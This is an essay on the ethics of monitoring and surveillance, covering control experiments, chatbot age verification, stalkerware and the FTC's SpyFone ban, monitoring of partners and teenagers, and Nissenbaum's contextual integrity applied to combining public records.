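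Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) ran the experiment four more times, using the two lower minimums and 476 subjects in all, and found a weaker result. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but the costs were usually too small to make control unprofitable. A minimum annoys generous people, but it also makes people give something when they would otherwise have given nothing, which can make up for the loss from the generous. Their subjects' answers to the original study's questionnaire about motivation in imagined jobs did resemble the original answers. People may expect to resent control more than their behaviour in the game suggests.

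The minimum of 5 is the revealing case for the ethics of checking. A giver who meant to hand over 25 loses nothing by it, because the rule forbids only transfers he was never going to make. If he now gives 12, the burden of the rule can't explain the drop, but his partner's choice to impose it probably does. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people react to what a precaution conveys as well as to the burden it places on them.

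The experiment can't show that the precaution wronged anybody. The players were strangers with no history, so the giver probably had no claim to his partner's trust. People sometimes resent things that don't wrong them, such as a fair exam mark, and a very forgiving person might give just as much after a real insult. So the smaller effect in the repetitions doesn't make showing suspicion any less wrong. A compulsory minimum also differs from a demand for information, because it restricts what someone does without finding anything out about him. A receiver who had demanded to know what the giver was planning would have been closer to the case of the husband with the receipt.

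### Checking one person and checking everyone

A shop assistant who asks only one customer to open his bag shows him, and the queue behind him, that she thinks he may be a thief. Nobody can infer that she suspects a particular customer if she asks them all. Falk and Kosfeld found something similar in that givers transferred more when the researchers imposed the minimum transfer themselves than when a receiver had chosen the same minimum.

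Defenders of routine checks can also argue that the checks protect innocent people. If two people count the till every night and money goes missing, the honest clerk has a record that clears her. Starting to count only after the loss amounts to an accusation. With a fixed routine, the person at the door also doesn't have to decide who looks suspicious, a decision that allows the kind of prejudice seen on Airbnb.

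This reply is convincing for strangers and institutions, provided that the check is slight and covers everyone. A warehouse that searches its packers on the way out but lets the managers leave unchecked has insulted the packers as a group. Making a check routine also doesn't make it less intrusive. A school that strip-searched a whole class to find a missing purse might insult no pupil in particular, but it would humiliate thirty children instead of one. Blanket checks reduce the insult to each person by making more innocent people submit, which is partly why the law often requires evidence about a particular person before a search. If a sample is enough, picking people at random can keep both the insult and the number of innocent people checked low.

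The reply doesn't apply to marriage, where there is nobody else to check. A couple can agree to show each other their receipts, and then neither is singling the other out. But if the husband proposes the arrangement on the evening his wife gets back from her trip, she will know that he suspects her.

### Chatbots that ask adults for proof of age

Companies that run chatbots must choose between targeted and blanket checks to find out which users are children. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), published in January, describes a system for ChatGPT that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The system uses signals such as the age of the account, the hours when the user is active and the user's stated age, and it defaults to the more restricted version when the estimate is uncertain. Since August, anyone the system estimates to be under 18 has been placed automatically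 in a separate version for teenagers, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). That version limits content such as graphic violence and romantic roleplay, and Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that the chatbot must not call itself the user's friend.

OpenAI estimates the age of every ChatGPT user it can, but asks for proof only from the people it flags. Its current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, explains that the system can move adults to the teenage version even if they gave a date of birth when they signed up. They then get an email and a prompt to verify their age through another company, Persona, which may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. Verification is optional, but adults who decline it stay under the teenage restrictions.

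TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who felt that ChatGPT had misread them and that they had to hand over more personal details to "beat the accusation". One user threatened to delete his account if the company asked him for a selfie.

"Accusation" seems a little strong. Being taken for seventeen doesn't insult anyone's character, and OpenAI's relationship with its users never entitled them to its trust. The complaint has more merit when the user has already stated her age, since the company is then not taking her word for it. But it knows that many teenagers lie about their age, and it can't tell her from them. The check also has a definite end, unlike the suspicious husband's, because OpenAI stops estimating a user's age once she has verified it.

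Her complaint about privacy is more serious. The company wants to know only whether she is over 18, but to prove it she must show her face or passport to a firm she never chose to deal with. If she refuses, the mistake stands. Someone who dislikes having her habits analysed can write to OpenAI to object, but the exemption promised on the help page requires verification, so she must prove her age to stop OpenAI from guessing it. OpenAI's *Teen safety freedom and privacy*, from September 2025, acknowledges part of this problem, calling requests for identity documents "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one.

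Checking everybody would remove the sense of being singled out, but it would intrude on many more people. The Decoder, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report from March 2026, said the system mistook roughly 12% of minors for adults. OpenAI has published no matching figure for adults, so suppose the system wrongly flags 5% of them. Among 1,000 users, of whom 100 are minors, it would ask 45 adults for proof and miss 12 minors. A universal check would ask all 900 adults and catch nearly all of the 12. Whether that is worth asking 855 more adults for selfies depends on how much the adult version harms teenagers and how safe the selfies are.

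Some governments have made age checks compulsory. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *OpenAI* reported in August 2026 that Australia requires age verification under threat of a fine, and that OpenAI had not yet introduced age estimation in the European Union, where the law tightly regulates automated profiling of minors. In Italy, OpenAI deactivates accounts whose holders miss a required verification deadline, as its *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* explains. An Italian who gets that notice has less reason to feel insulted than an American whom the system has mistaken for a teenager, because the demand comes from a legal requirement, not a judgment about how she types or when she sleeps. But if she misses the deadline, she loses her account until she provides proof, whereas the American can ignore the request and keep using a restricted chatbot.

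## Monitoring partners and children

People who live together tend to know each other's passcodes, so partners and parents can often look through a phone without asking, while a company that wants proof of a user's age has to ask for it. Partners and parents may also have better reason to look than a company does, since a person can lose her savings or her health because of a partner's lies, and parents have to keep their children safe.

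In *Privacy or Transparency?* (2024), Doerfler, Turk and colleagues surveyed 531 people about phones and relationships. In about 55% of the couples for which they had full information, each partner could get into the other's phone. They also analysed a 2019 survey of 2,050 Americans by the security company Norton, in which 42% of respondents under 35 had looked at a partner's messages, calls, emails or photos without consent.

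### What stalkerware collects

Stalkerware is software that someone installs on another person's device to monitor that person secretly. In *I've investigated 'stalkerware' for five years. Here's what I've learned*, the reporter Whittaker explains that the buyer usually needs physical access to the victim's Android phone or, if she has an iPhone, her iCloud password. The software stays hidden and uploads her messages, photos, passwords and location to a server, where the buyer can see them. Some versions can also switch on the microphone or camera. Because stalkerware keeps copying data, the buyer can learn more than by scrolling through an unlocked phone once, including things they only later think to look for.

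*Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) presents a messaging system for people whose partners may be watching them, and describes surveillance by a partner as the most common form of domestic abuse involving technology. An abuser who can read his wife's messages will know if she writes to a lawyer or a shelter, and one who can see her location can follow her when she leaves. Stalking by partners is common with or without software. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) cites an American government survey from 2016 and 2017 in which 13.5% of women and 5.2% of men had experienced it.

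Nobody knows how many people use stalkerware. *The State of Stalkerware in 2019* (2021), by the security company Kaspersky, reports that it was found on the phones of 40,386 customers in 2018 and 67,500 in 2019. Security MEA gives Kaspersky's figure for 2023 as 31,031, and Kaspersky's *Half of adults have experienced tech-enabled abuse, but most don’t recognize it* (2026) puts the total for 2024 and 2025 together at just over 34,000. These figures suggest a steep fall, though only on phones that run Kaspersky's software. AV-Comparatives' *Stalkerware Detection Test 2025* also found noticeably fewer vendors than before. Whittaker, who has seen many of the industry's leaked databases, thinks millions of people use stalkerware every day. In the Norton survey, 15% of men and 6% of women said they had used an app to monitor a partner's messages, calls or photos.

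### The ban on SpyFone

In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, took action against the stalkerware company SpyFone and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman. The FTC alleged that SpyFone's apps secretly collected photos, text messages, web histories and locations, and let buyers send fake texts in the phone owner's name. One app could also take pictures and record calls remotely. Buyers had to disable some of the phone's protections to install the apps, which appeared in the phone's settings only as "System Service". That label undermines the defence that a seller can't know how customers will use a product, because an app doesn't need to be disguised if the phone's owner has agreed to it.

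Zuckerman settled, and in December 2021 the FTC approved an order that bans him from selling or promoting any surveillance app or service. It also requires him to run a security programme at any of his businesses that collect personal information online, and to have outsiders assess it every two years. In June 2025 he asked the FTC to lift the order or exempt his new businesses. He said complying cost him over $100,000 a year and served no purpose now that SpyFone had closed.

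The FTC received 27 public comments, of which about 21 opposed Zuckerman's request. Of the six supportive comments, two came from his close friends and one from Zuckerman himself. On 5 December 2025 the FTC refused the request and left the ban fully in place. It replied that SpyFone's closure was an intended result of the order, that some of his current businesses still collected a lot of personal information, and that he had failed to comply in three of the previous four years. The National Network to End Domestic Violence, which had urged the FTC to keep the ban, welcomed the decision in *A Preventive Win for Survivor Safety* (2025).

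### When the watchers leak

Stalkerware companies are bad at protecting the data they collect. Whittaker counts at least 26 that have been hacked or have otherwise exposed people's data since 2017. In August 2018 an intruder got into the server of one of them, SpyFone, and reached photos, recordings and locations belonging to about 2,200 people. Zuckerman told customers that he was working with security firms and the police, but he was working with neither. The exposed data also included 44,000 email addresses, and Have I Been Pwned's *SpyFone Data Breach* notes that many probably belonged to people who had only been in contact with the monitored phones.

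More recent leaks have been larger. In June 2024 a breach at SpyX exposed almost two million email addresses and, in plain text, the Apple passwords of people whom customers were probably watching, according to Have I Been Pwned's *SpyX Data Breach*. In 2025 a researcher found that anyone with the right technical skill could get into the database of Catwatchful, an app sold for monitoring children. According to Malwarebytes' *Catwatchful “child monitoring” app exposes victims’ data*, it held data from 26,000 victims' phones. That is more phones than Kaspersky finds in a typical recent year.

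A leak can also come from the person doing the spying. Fowler (2026), in *Celebrities’ and influencers’ private communications exposed in stalkerware data breach*, describes finding 86,859 screenshots from one European celebrity's phone in an open database. Whoever was monitoring the phone had apparently set up the storage without a password. The screenshots included invoices, identity documents, video calls, and private chats with friends, relatives and business associates.

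The hotel manager who spies and tells nobody is therefore a poor model for a stalkerware customer. Even if the customer tells nobody what he reads, he has given a copy to a company he knows little about, which puts his partner and everyone who writes to her at risk. They may never learn that they were watched, in which case they can't tell a court how it affected them. The Record's *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time* reports that Bryan Fleming, whose company pcTattletale sold software for spying on spouses, received a $5,000 fine and no further jail time in April 2026. Heise's *Stalkerware sales treated lightly by US court* suggests that the sentence may have been light partly because no victim sent the judge a statement.

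### Reasons for searching a partner's phone

When people explain why they searched a partner's phone, they mostly mention infidelity. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) identifies an appeal to autonomy as the main argument for what it calls intimate surveillance, which includes tracking a partner's activities. Applied to an affair, the argument would presumably be that a woman who suspects her partner can't freely choose to stay with him unless she knows whether he is having one. That is an excellent reason for him to tell her the truth but, as with Allen's missing wage statement, being owed an answer doesn't entitle her to take it without his consent.

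She can also make her choice without proof. She needs good evidence to condemn him as a cheat, but not to say that she no longer trusts him and can't live like this, which is true whatever he does on Thursdays. If she leaves for that reason, she isn't accusing him of anything. Leaving may still be a sad mistake, especially if he is seeing a grief counsellor, so she should ask first. If he won't answer, he has had his chance to prevent it. Suspected infidelity can therefore justify asking, and eventually leaving, but not searching.

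Fear for her health supports the same conclusion. If she worries about an infection, she can get tested and insist on condoms. Finding nothing on his phone would not show that she was safe. If she fears that he will hurt her, she has reason to get away from him now, whether or not his messages confirm her fear.

Monitoring a partner is harder to rule out when money is at stake. The New Atlantis quotes a satisfied customer of a monitoring program called Spector, a mother of three young children who discovered that her husband was about to empty their bank account and leave her. Asking him might have made him do it sooner. She could probably have looked at the joint account, spoken to the bank and seen a lawyer without reading his conversations. But if none of those would have worked in time, Allen's exception for self-protection seems to cover a search for his plans about the money. This is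 about as strong as the case for searching gets, and it still wouldn't justify everything that Spector recorded. Her story is also a selected one, because companies don't publish letters from customers who spied on a faithful husband and found nothing.

Some people say they monitor their partner for the partner's sake. In the Norton survey, 24% of those who had snooped gave their partner's safety as a reason. One woman told Doerfler and colleagues that she tracks her partner's location and phone activity because he has a drinking problem. Allen allows similar monitoring if the person has asked for it, as when a recovering addict gives a friend his key and tells her to search his flat at any time. She also allows it for adults who cannot look after themselves, such as someone with Alzheimer's disease. Otherwise, an adult who drinks too much can decide whose help he wants. His partner may ask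 him whether he has been drinking, and she may refuse to live with him if he has.

A woman whose partner has lied to her has a stronger argument for searching his phone. He can hardly complain if she stops taking his word, and perhaps he has lost some of his claim to be left alone. But even if he has lost all of it, the phone also holds messages from his sister, who still has her own claim to privacy. Catching him in another lie also matters less, because the lies she already knows about may be enough reason to leave him.

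The last common defence is that the couple had agreed to share their devices. Doerfler and colleagues found that about 80% of respondents accepted sharing a phone's PIN, yet 87% thought it problematic or toxic to check a partner's text history. Similarly, 42% objected to couples sharing their location, but 85% objected to one partner checking the other's location history. Most people evidently don't think that giving a partner a passcode to look up directions also gives them permission to read everything on the phone.

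If a couple explicitly agree that each may read anything on the other's phone, neither wrongs the other by looking, although the people who write to them never agreed to it. But this permission counts only to the extent that each is free to withdraw it. A 23-year-old respondent said she would wonder what someone was hiding if they were uncomfortable with such openness. When refusal looks like guilt, agreeing may be the only way to avoid a quarrel or, in an abusive relationship, being hit.

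### Gathering evidence of abuse

Someone who collects evidence of abuse is in a different position, because most of the evidence concerns what her partner has done to her. She can save the threats he sends, photograph her injuries and keep a diary of what happened without intruding on him. If she secretly records him threatening her, she deceives him about who may hear it, but he isn't entitled to have his threats kept private. The recording may still be illegal, since some American states forbid recording a conversation unless everyone in it consents.

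Searching his phone needs more justification, but sometimes she has it. If she has good reason to think he is tracking her, looking for the app or account he uses is self-defence, and what she finds there is largely information about herself. The strongest objection is that searching could be dangerous. Kaspersky advises people who find stalkerware on their own phones to contact a support organisation from a different device, and not to remove the stalkerware straight away, because the abuser may notice and become more violent. Fowler adds that they may need to report it before removing it, so that the police can document it. Doerfler and colleagues suggest that phones could record when and how someone unlocked them, which might give victims evidence without a search.

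An abusive husband may also say he is gathering evidence. But if he collects his wife's conversations with her friends, he learns about her life away from him rather than about anything she has done to him.

### What changes when the subject is a child

Parents have an authority over young children that no adult has over a partner. A mother may decide whom her six-year-old visits and which games he plays, and she hardly wrongs him by reading his messages, since he can't yet judge whom to trust. Her authority is for his benefit, so it should shrink as he becomes able to run his own life. At fifteen he can keep a friend's secret and manage most quarrels alone, and he needs practice at both. He may still judge some dangers poorly, so his mother can have reason to watch for those and leave the rest of his life alone.

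Parents also have a duty to protect their children, so not looking can be a failure too. Allen points to the Columbine school massacre, whose perpetrators kept weapons at home without their parents' knowledge. She thinks parents may inspect a teenager's room for signs of trouble, and that a serious risk of suicide, violence or drug abuse justifies intense monitoring.

Searching a room because there are signs of trouble is different from searching it to see whether there are any. Nearly every teenager could in principle be hiding something terrible, so the second policy would allow parents to search every teenager's room until the child moves out, and would make no allowance for the child's growing competence. A parent who has noticed that her son is giving away his belongings has a much better reason to open his drawers than one who has read about a massacre.

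### How parents come to know things

Whether watching teenagers protects them is partly an empirical question. Psychologists had long found that teenagers get into less trouble when their parents know where they are and what they are doing, and many concluded that parents should watch them more closely. In *Parental Monitoring*, Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr (2000) noticed that the earlier studies had mostly measured what parents knew, not how they found out.

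Researchers gave questionnaires to 703 14-year-olds in central Sweden and to their parents. The questions distinguished three ways parents learned what their children were doing: the children volunteered it, the parents asked, or the parents enforced rules, such as having to say beforehand where one is going. Parents learned mainly from what their children chose to tell them. Of the three, this was also the most closely linked to less delinquency, whether the researchers used the children's answers or the parents'.

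This finding came from a single point in time, so delinquency may explain the lack of disclosure rather than result from it. A boy can more easily tell his mother about evenings at chess club than about evenings spent shoplifting. Kerr, Stattin and William Burk (2010), in *A Reinterpretation of Parental Monitoring in Longitudinal Perspective*, therefore followed 938 seventh and eighth graders and their parents over two years. Disclosure predicted both how much parents knew later and changes in delinquency, while parents' questions and rules predicted neither.

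However, Anne Fletcher, Laurence Steinberg and Meeshay Williams-Wheeler (2004), in *Parental Influences on Adolescent Problem Behavior*, reported from American data that parental control did contribute to what parents knew and to keeping teenagers out of trouble. So it would be rash to tell parents that rules are useless. But secretly reading a child's diary is different from openly setting rules and asking questions.

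Skyler Hawk and colleagues (2013), in *I Still Haven't Found What I'm Looking For*, came closer to studying that. They followed 497 Dutch adolescents, aged about 13 at the start, and both their parents for three years. When the adolescents reported more invasion of their privacy, their mothers and fathers reported knowing less about them a year later. The children's growing secrecy helped to explain this link for mothers but not for fathers.

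This study measured only the invasions that children noticed, so it doesn't show what happens if a parent is never caught. It also can't rule out that something else, such as a family quarrel, led to both the snooping and the silence. Even so, a parent who relies mostly on her child to tell her about his life has a lot to lose if he finds out that she has been reading his messages.

### Parental controls on chatbots

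AI companies have recently had to decide how much parents should see. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Their 16-year-old son had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before his death. The company introduced parental controls the next month. A parent and a teenager must both agree to link their accounts. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off features such as voice mode, memory and image generation, but can't read the conversations. If the system detects signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm, trained staff review the case, and OpenAI alerts the parent if they find acute distress. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI then notifies the parent.

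Other companies chose differently. In March 2025 Character.AI, which lets people talk to fictional characters, began offering parents a weekly email showing how long their child had spent on the service and which characters the child talked to most, but not the content of the chats. It banned open-ended chats for under-18s that November. Meta announced in October 2025 that parents would be able to block its AI characters and see which topics their teenagers discussed with its AI. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready.

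An alert about suicide risk fits the duty of protection well, because the parent learns of a danger she would want to act on without seeing the boy's questions about acne. But software still has to scan the conversations, and a stranger may read some of them. The alert system can also miss a child in danger or alarm the parents of one who was writing a sad story.

If parents get only a list of the topics their child discussed, strangers read less of the child's conversations, but the list may still tell parents more than they need to know. Suppose a boy asks a chatbot how to tell his family that he is gay. If "sexuality" appears in a summary on his father's phone, the boy, who was in no danger until then, has lost the chance to tell his father himself.

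### Open and secret monitoring

An advantage of these controls is that the teenager knows about them, so he can decide what to type, object to the arrangement, or argue that he has outgrown it. Many monitoring apps don't give him that chance. Catwatchful, for example, advertised itself as invisible and undetectable. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025) cites research in which several apps marketed for monitoring children also promoted spying on partners. *Thwart Me If You Can* (2025) cites a finding that many parental-control apps from outside the official app stores work as covert surveillance tools and often send sensitive data without encryption. A parent who buys one of these apps may be giving her child's photos to the same sort of company that has leaked other people's photos.

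The case for secrecy is that a child who knows about the monitoring can evade it, perhaps by borrowing a friend's phone. Open monitoring will therefore often miss a teenager determined to hide something. But it can still prevent harm, since a child may stay out of a chatroom if he knows his mother can see that he was there. A parent who monitors secretly can only discover the harm, and to do anything about it she will usually have to reveal how she knows.

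Allen would let the parent of a dangerously overweight child track what he buys for lunch at school, secretly if necessary. Secrecy seems unnecessary, since the parent pays for the lunches and could tell him that she looks at the account. If he then buys crisps with his pocket money, she will know less about his diet, but he won't find out that his mother has been watching him behind his back.

Secret monitoring is easier to defend when a particular danger is serious and asking would make it worse. Suppose a mother sees a message on her 13-year-old daughter's screen from a man who wants to meet her on Saturday and tells her to keep it quiet. If the mother asks about it, her daughter might warn him, and he might delete his account and find another girl. The mother may read that conversation without asking, and she should probably take it to the police. She has no similar reason to read her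 daughter's messages to her best friend. Once her daughter is safe, the mother should tell her what she read and why.

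## Compiling facts that are each public

People can learn a great deal about someone by putting together facts that anyone may look at, which privacy scholars call aggregation. It is hard to see how this could wrong anybody, since it doesn't involve opening something a person has closed to others, as a mother does when she reads her daughter's private messages. A woman has no complaint if a stranger reads her time in a ten-kilometre race or looks up who owns her house, so it is unclear why she should have one if he does both and thinks about the results.

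### From a first name to a daily routine

Suppose a man writes to a woman on a dating app and she doesn't reply. Her profile gives only her first name, Ingrid, and a photograph of her at the gym. They live in a city of 300,000 people, where one person in 500 has that name, so the name alone leaves 600 candidates. The gym's logo is on the wall behind her. If one resident in 200 belongs to that gym, he can expect about three Ingrids there. She is wearing a shirt from a local race, and the published results include one Ingrid of about the right age, with her surname. A public property record lists a woman with that full name as the owner of a house nearby. The photograph's caption mentions her usual class on Tuesday and Thursday evenings, so he now has her address and knows when she will be walking home.

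He could be wrong. Another woman may have the same name, and then he will turn up at a stranger's house. But if he is right, he knows something that none of his sources contained. The property record doesn't connect the owner with the woman in the photograph, and the photograph doesn't show a house. The connections between these public facts were not themselves public. That solves only part of the puzzle, because he made the connections by thinking, which people don't normally need permission to do.

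### Contextual integrity

The best-known explanation of what went wrong is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. On her view, such flows are not wrong in themselves. Patients describe their symptoms to doctors, and tenants show landlords what they earn. Nobody loses privacy as long as these flows fit the norms of the setting, or context, in which they occur.

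A norm of this kind has five parameters:

- the sender, who passes the information on
- the recipient, who gets it
- the subject, whom it is about
- the type of information, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a salary
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information passes, for instance with the subject's consent, in confidence, for money or because the law requires it

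One norm of health care might be that a family doctor (sender) may give a specialist (recipient) a patient's (subject) test results (type of information) in confidence (transmission principle). The doctor breaches this norm if she gives the results to the patient's employer or sells them to the specialist.

To test whether a new practice breaches a norm, one describes the old and new flows in these terms and compares them. Nissenbaum's example is a video camera in the street. The camera changes the transmission principle even though, as its defenders point out, any passer-by could see the same people. You can see a passer-by looking at you, but you can't see whoever is watching through the camera. Similarly, one company that records ten of your shopping trips is a different recipient from ten people who each glimpse your trolley on a different day.

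The table does this for Ingrid.

| Parameter | Race result | Property record | What the man works out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Race organiser | Public registry | Nobody, or Ingrid without knowing it |
| Recipient | Runners and people who follow the sport | Buyers, lenders, neighbours | A man she chose not to answer |
| Subject | Ingrid as a runner | Ingrid as an owner | Ingrid as a woman going home |
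| Type of information | Name, age, finishing time | Ownership of a house | Where she lives and when she is out |
| Transmission principle | A condition of entering | The law requires it | Without her knowledge |

By the usual norm, a woman chooses whom to tell the information in the last column. The man's inference breaches that norm, even if each of his sources respected its own. Nissenbaum argues that permission to hold some facts doesn't extend to whatever can be inferred from them. The American retailer Target, for instance, analysed purchases to work out which customers were pregnant. Customers may accept that a shop knows what they bought and still object to its knowing that they are pregnant. The entry for the sender is awkward because nobody sent the man anything about Ingrid's evenings. Nissenbaum's theory can cover this case if information counts as flowing whenever it ends up with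 someone new, but "flow" is then a slightly misleading word.

To decide whether a breach makes the new flow wrong, Nissenbaum adds a second step. She weighs the interests of everyone affected, then ethical and political values such as freedom and fairness, and finally the purposes of the setting. Medical confidentiality protects patients from embarrassment, but it also serves the purpose of medicine, because patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away. The same purpose can support disclosure against a patient's wishes, as when a doctor reports an infectious disease to the health authorities.

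Race organisers publish results so that runners can compare times and see that the right person won. Property records let buyers check that the seller owns the house. Neither purpose requires helping a stranger find Ingrid, and if women came to expect that strangers would use the records this way, some would enter races under false names or stop entering. If a neighbour sees water pouring out from under her door, looks up the owner and reaches her through her running club, he has also combined records outside their original settings, but she will probably be grateful. A club statistician who collects her times from twenty races has compiled more facts than the stranger or the neighbour, but uses them only within the sport. So under the theory, compiling facts isn't wrong in itself, which seems right.

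### Norms as formal rules

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006), by Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, translates parts of the theory into formal logic. *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, by Datta, Blocki and colleagues, explains the model and its later versions. In the model, agents have roles, such as patient or doctor, and send one another information about particular subjects. A history is a sequence of these actions, and the rules separate histories that respect privacy from those that don't.

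The rules are of two kinds. A positive norm permits a transmission if some condition holds, and a negative norm forbids it unless some condition holds. Among the norms that apply to it, a transmission must satisfy at least one positive norm and every negative norm:

acceptable = (P₁ or P₂ or …) and (N₁ and N₂ and …)

American health-privacy law contains both positive and negative norms. A positive norm lets a clinic disclose health information for treatment. A negative norm forbids using or disclosing psychotherapy notes without the patient's authorisation, with a few exceptions. If a therapist sends her notes to a surgeon treating the same patient, she satisfies the positive norm because the purpose is treatment, but she violates the negative one unless the patient has authorised the disclosure. She does not need authorisation to reread the notes before the patient's next session, because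 one of the exceptions covers the person who wrote them.

Rules can also refer to the past and the future. A blog post, *Economist on Contextual Integrity* (2007), reproduces The Economist's account of how Barth would write out one rule from American financial law. In slightly different notation, it is:

send(bank, outsider, customer's data) → previously send(bank, customer, notice) or eventually send(bank, customer, notice)

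Because the notice may come later, nobody can tell at the moment of disclosure whether the bank has complied. Datta and colleagues therefore rely on checking records afterwards as well as blocking transmissions beforehand. They also leave some conditions to human auditors, because a computer often can't establish someone's purpose or beliefs.

That limitation matters a great deal for Ingrid. A registry could allow only buyers and lenders to search it, but the man can say he is a buyer, and the registry can't tell that he has just been reading race results. Each organisation receives one unremarkable request and doesn't know about the others. Formal rules therefore work much better for governing a hospital, which controls and logs its own records, than for preventing someone from combining records that several organisations hold.

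### Whether the theory favours custom

Nissenbaum begins with a presumption in favour of existing norms, so critics can accuse her of siding with custom. The objection is serious because custom is often unfair. One norm she cites is that people don't ask their co-workers what they earn. If women who suspect that their firm underpays them collect everyone's salaries in a spreadsheet, they breach that norm, and the presumption counts against them.

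She replies that the presumption can be overturned, and that she gives it weight because a long-standing norm usually reflects a settled compromise between many interests. She concedes that critics may find this naive, since powerful people may have entrenched the norm for their own benefit, but she hopes her second step will expose such cases. It probably would in the salary example, because fair pay is an important value and the secrecy mainly serves the employer.

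This is a good defence against the charge of conservatism, but it makes the verdict depend mostly on the second step, and Nissenbaum gives no rule for weighing interests, values and purposes that conflict. She also now accepts that some practices are too new to have a customary counterpart, and would take those straight to the second step. In practice, people may not reach that step. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024), in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, observe that studies of how people use technology mostly apply the theory to identify which flows are appropriate and rarely use the whole framework to evaluate them. Researchers have also begun to use the theory to test AI agents, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *Say Something Else*. A test that only measures agreement with existing expectations would reproduce any unfairness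 in them.

### What people give up when they publish something

Another approach starts from how someone could lose her right to privacy over a fact. Thomson holds that people can waive the right by accident. If you leave a private picture where a visitor would have to go to some trouble to avoid seeing it, you have waived your right that she not look, even though you didn't want her to. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, reply that people waive rights only on purpose. A driver who leaves his keys in the car hasn't given the car away. Carelessness can at most make it impossible for others to fulfil some of their duties. If your neighbours quarrel with the windows open, you can't help hearing them, but you can avoid listening closely and repeating what they say.

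Rumbold and Wilson extend this to inference with the case of Annabel, a famous actress who posts her genetic code online to encourage people to donate theirs for research. She doesn't realise that it reveals a rare disorder she has kept secret. Brian, a researcher, works this out and tells the newspapers. Annabel meant to publish the code but not the diagnosis, so they hold that Brian violates her right to privacy. Thomson's view seems to imply that he doesn't.

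In 2014 Samaritans, a British charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline, launched an app called Radar. People who signed up got an alert when someone they followed on Twitter seemed to be in distress. The charity scanned people's tweets without telling them or asking their permission, and said privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. After a public outcry, it withdrew the app nine days after launch and never brought it back.

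Thomson's view is especially weak for Ingrid's property record. The law required her name to appear there, and she could have kept it out only by not buying a house, so it would be odd to say she waived anything. She published the photograph on purpose, however, so one could say she accepted the risks of doing so.

Rumbold and Wilson's view implies that if Sherlock Holmes meets Annabel at a party and tries to deduce her illness from her anecdotes, he infringes her right to privacy even if he never tells anyone. They accept this but qualify it. Holmes has no duty to avoid an inference he can't help making, and he has a duty to avoid others only if he has reason to think Annabel would want the fact kept private. An infringement can also be justified overall, as when a detective looks into a suspect's life. They think researchers may look for signs of flu in people's tweets, because few people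 mind others knowing they have flu, but should not look for signs of suicidal thoughts.

The condition about having reason to think she would mind works well in Ingrid's case, since a man she has ignored has little reason to think she wants him to have her address. It works less well when people are hiding something they shouldn't. Rumbold and Wilson imagine a friend who claims to have spent the summer training as a chef and then serves a dinner that gives him away. If a guest is still unsure and checks the cookery school's published class list, then on their account he seems to infringe the friend's right to privacy, because he knows the friend wants the truth hidden. It is more plausible that the friend never had a right to be believed. To say so, Rumbold and Wilson would need an account of which secrets people are entitled to keep, which Nissenbaum's norms might provide but a person's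 intentions can't.

### Whether anyone can own a conclusion

Someone who sides with Thomson can argue more directly, without appealing to waived rights. The man is allowed to know each of the facts about Ingrid and to reason from them. It seems to follow that he is allowed to know whatever they imply, and that she can't own a conclusion merely because it is about her. If he follows her home, he wrongs her, and the law can punish him for that without regulating his thoughts.

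Other cases support this argument. Nissenbaum repeats a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which a priest lets slip that the first person who confessed to him had committed a murder. Later, a man greets the priest at a party and mentions that he was the first to confess to him. A guest who heard both remarks now knows that the man is a murderer, and it would be absurd to say that the guest has wronged him. Combining records can also expose people who deserve it. In the 1980s, American officials could compare lists of welfare recipients and federal employees to find people claiming benefits while on the government payroll.

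Nobody owns conclusions, but Ingrid can still object to how the man reached his. He spent an evening looking for the home of a woman who had shown no interest in him. A man who followed her through the streets every day would wrong her even if he did nothing else. That is true although he would see only what any passer-by may see, and she doesn't own her route. (American courts have faced a related question about police use of location records.) The guest at the party did nothing like this, because he only happened to hear the two remarks.

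Nissenbaum also rejects the inference that compiling facts is acceptable because each fact is public. Farmers can buy fertiliser and anyone can buy diesel fuel, but nobody would defend making a bomb on the ground that its ingredients are harmless. The comparison is extreme, since a bomb is dangerous in a way that an address usually isn't, but it shows that acceptable parts can make an objectionable whole. The legal scholar Jane Yakowitz, who generally opposes privacy limits on research data, would make it a crime for researchers to re-identify people in anonymised datasets. So people who value open data can accept that nobody is entitled to try to work out everything the data could reveal.

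The man therefore wrongs Ingrid by deliberately searching for information he has good reason to think she wants to keep from him, when nothing he owes to her or anyone else justifies the search. The neighbour with the burst pipe has good reason to think she would not want to keep it from them.

### Practical obscurity

The US Supreme Court considered compilation in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). Journalists had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico. State investigators had linked his family's company to organised crime. Such a record lists a person's arrests, charges and convictions, most of which are public somewhere. The Court still ruled that the FBI could withhold Medico's record. It saw a vast difference between records scattered among courthouses and police stations across the country and a single computerised summary.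 It held that people have a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of the scattered records.

The ruling concerned what the government must release under the Freedom of Information Act, so a reporter could still visit every courthouse herself. But its reasoning applies more widely, because it treats the effort of finding information as part of what protects people. Tunick similarly argues in *Balancing Privacy and Free Speech* that people can have a legitimate interest in how far information about them spreads.

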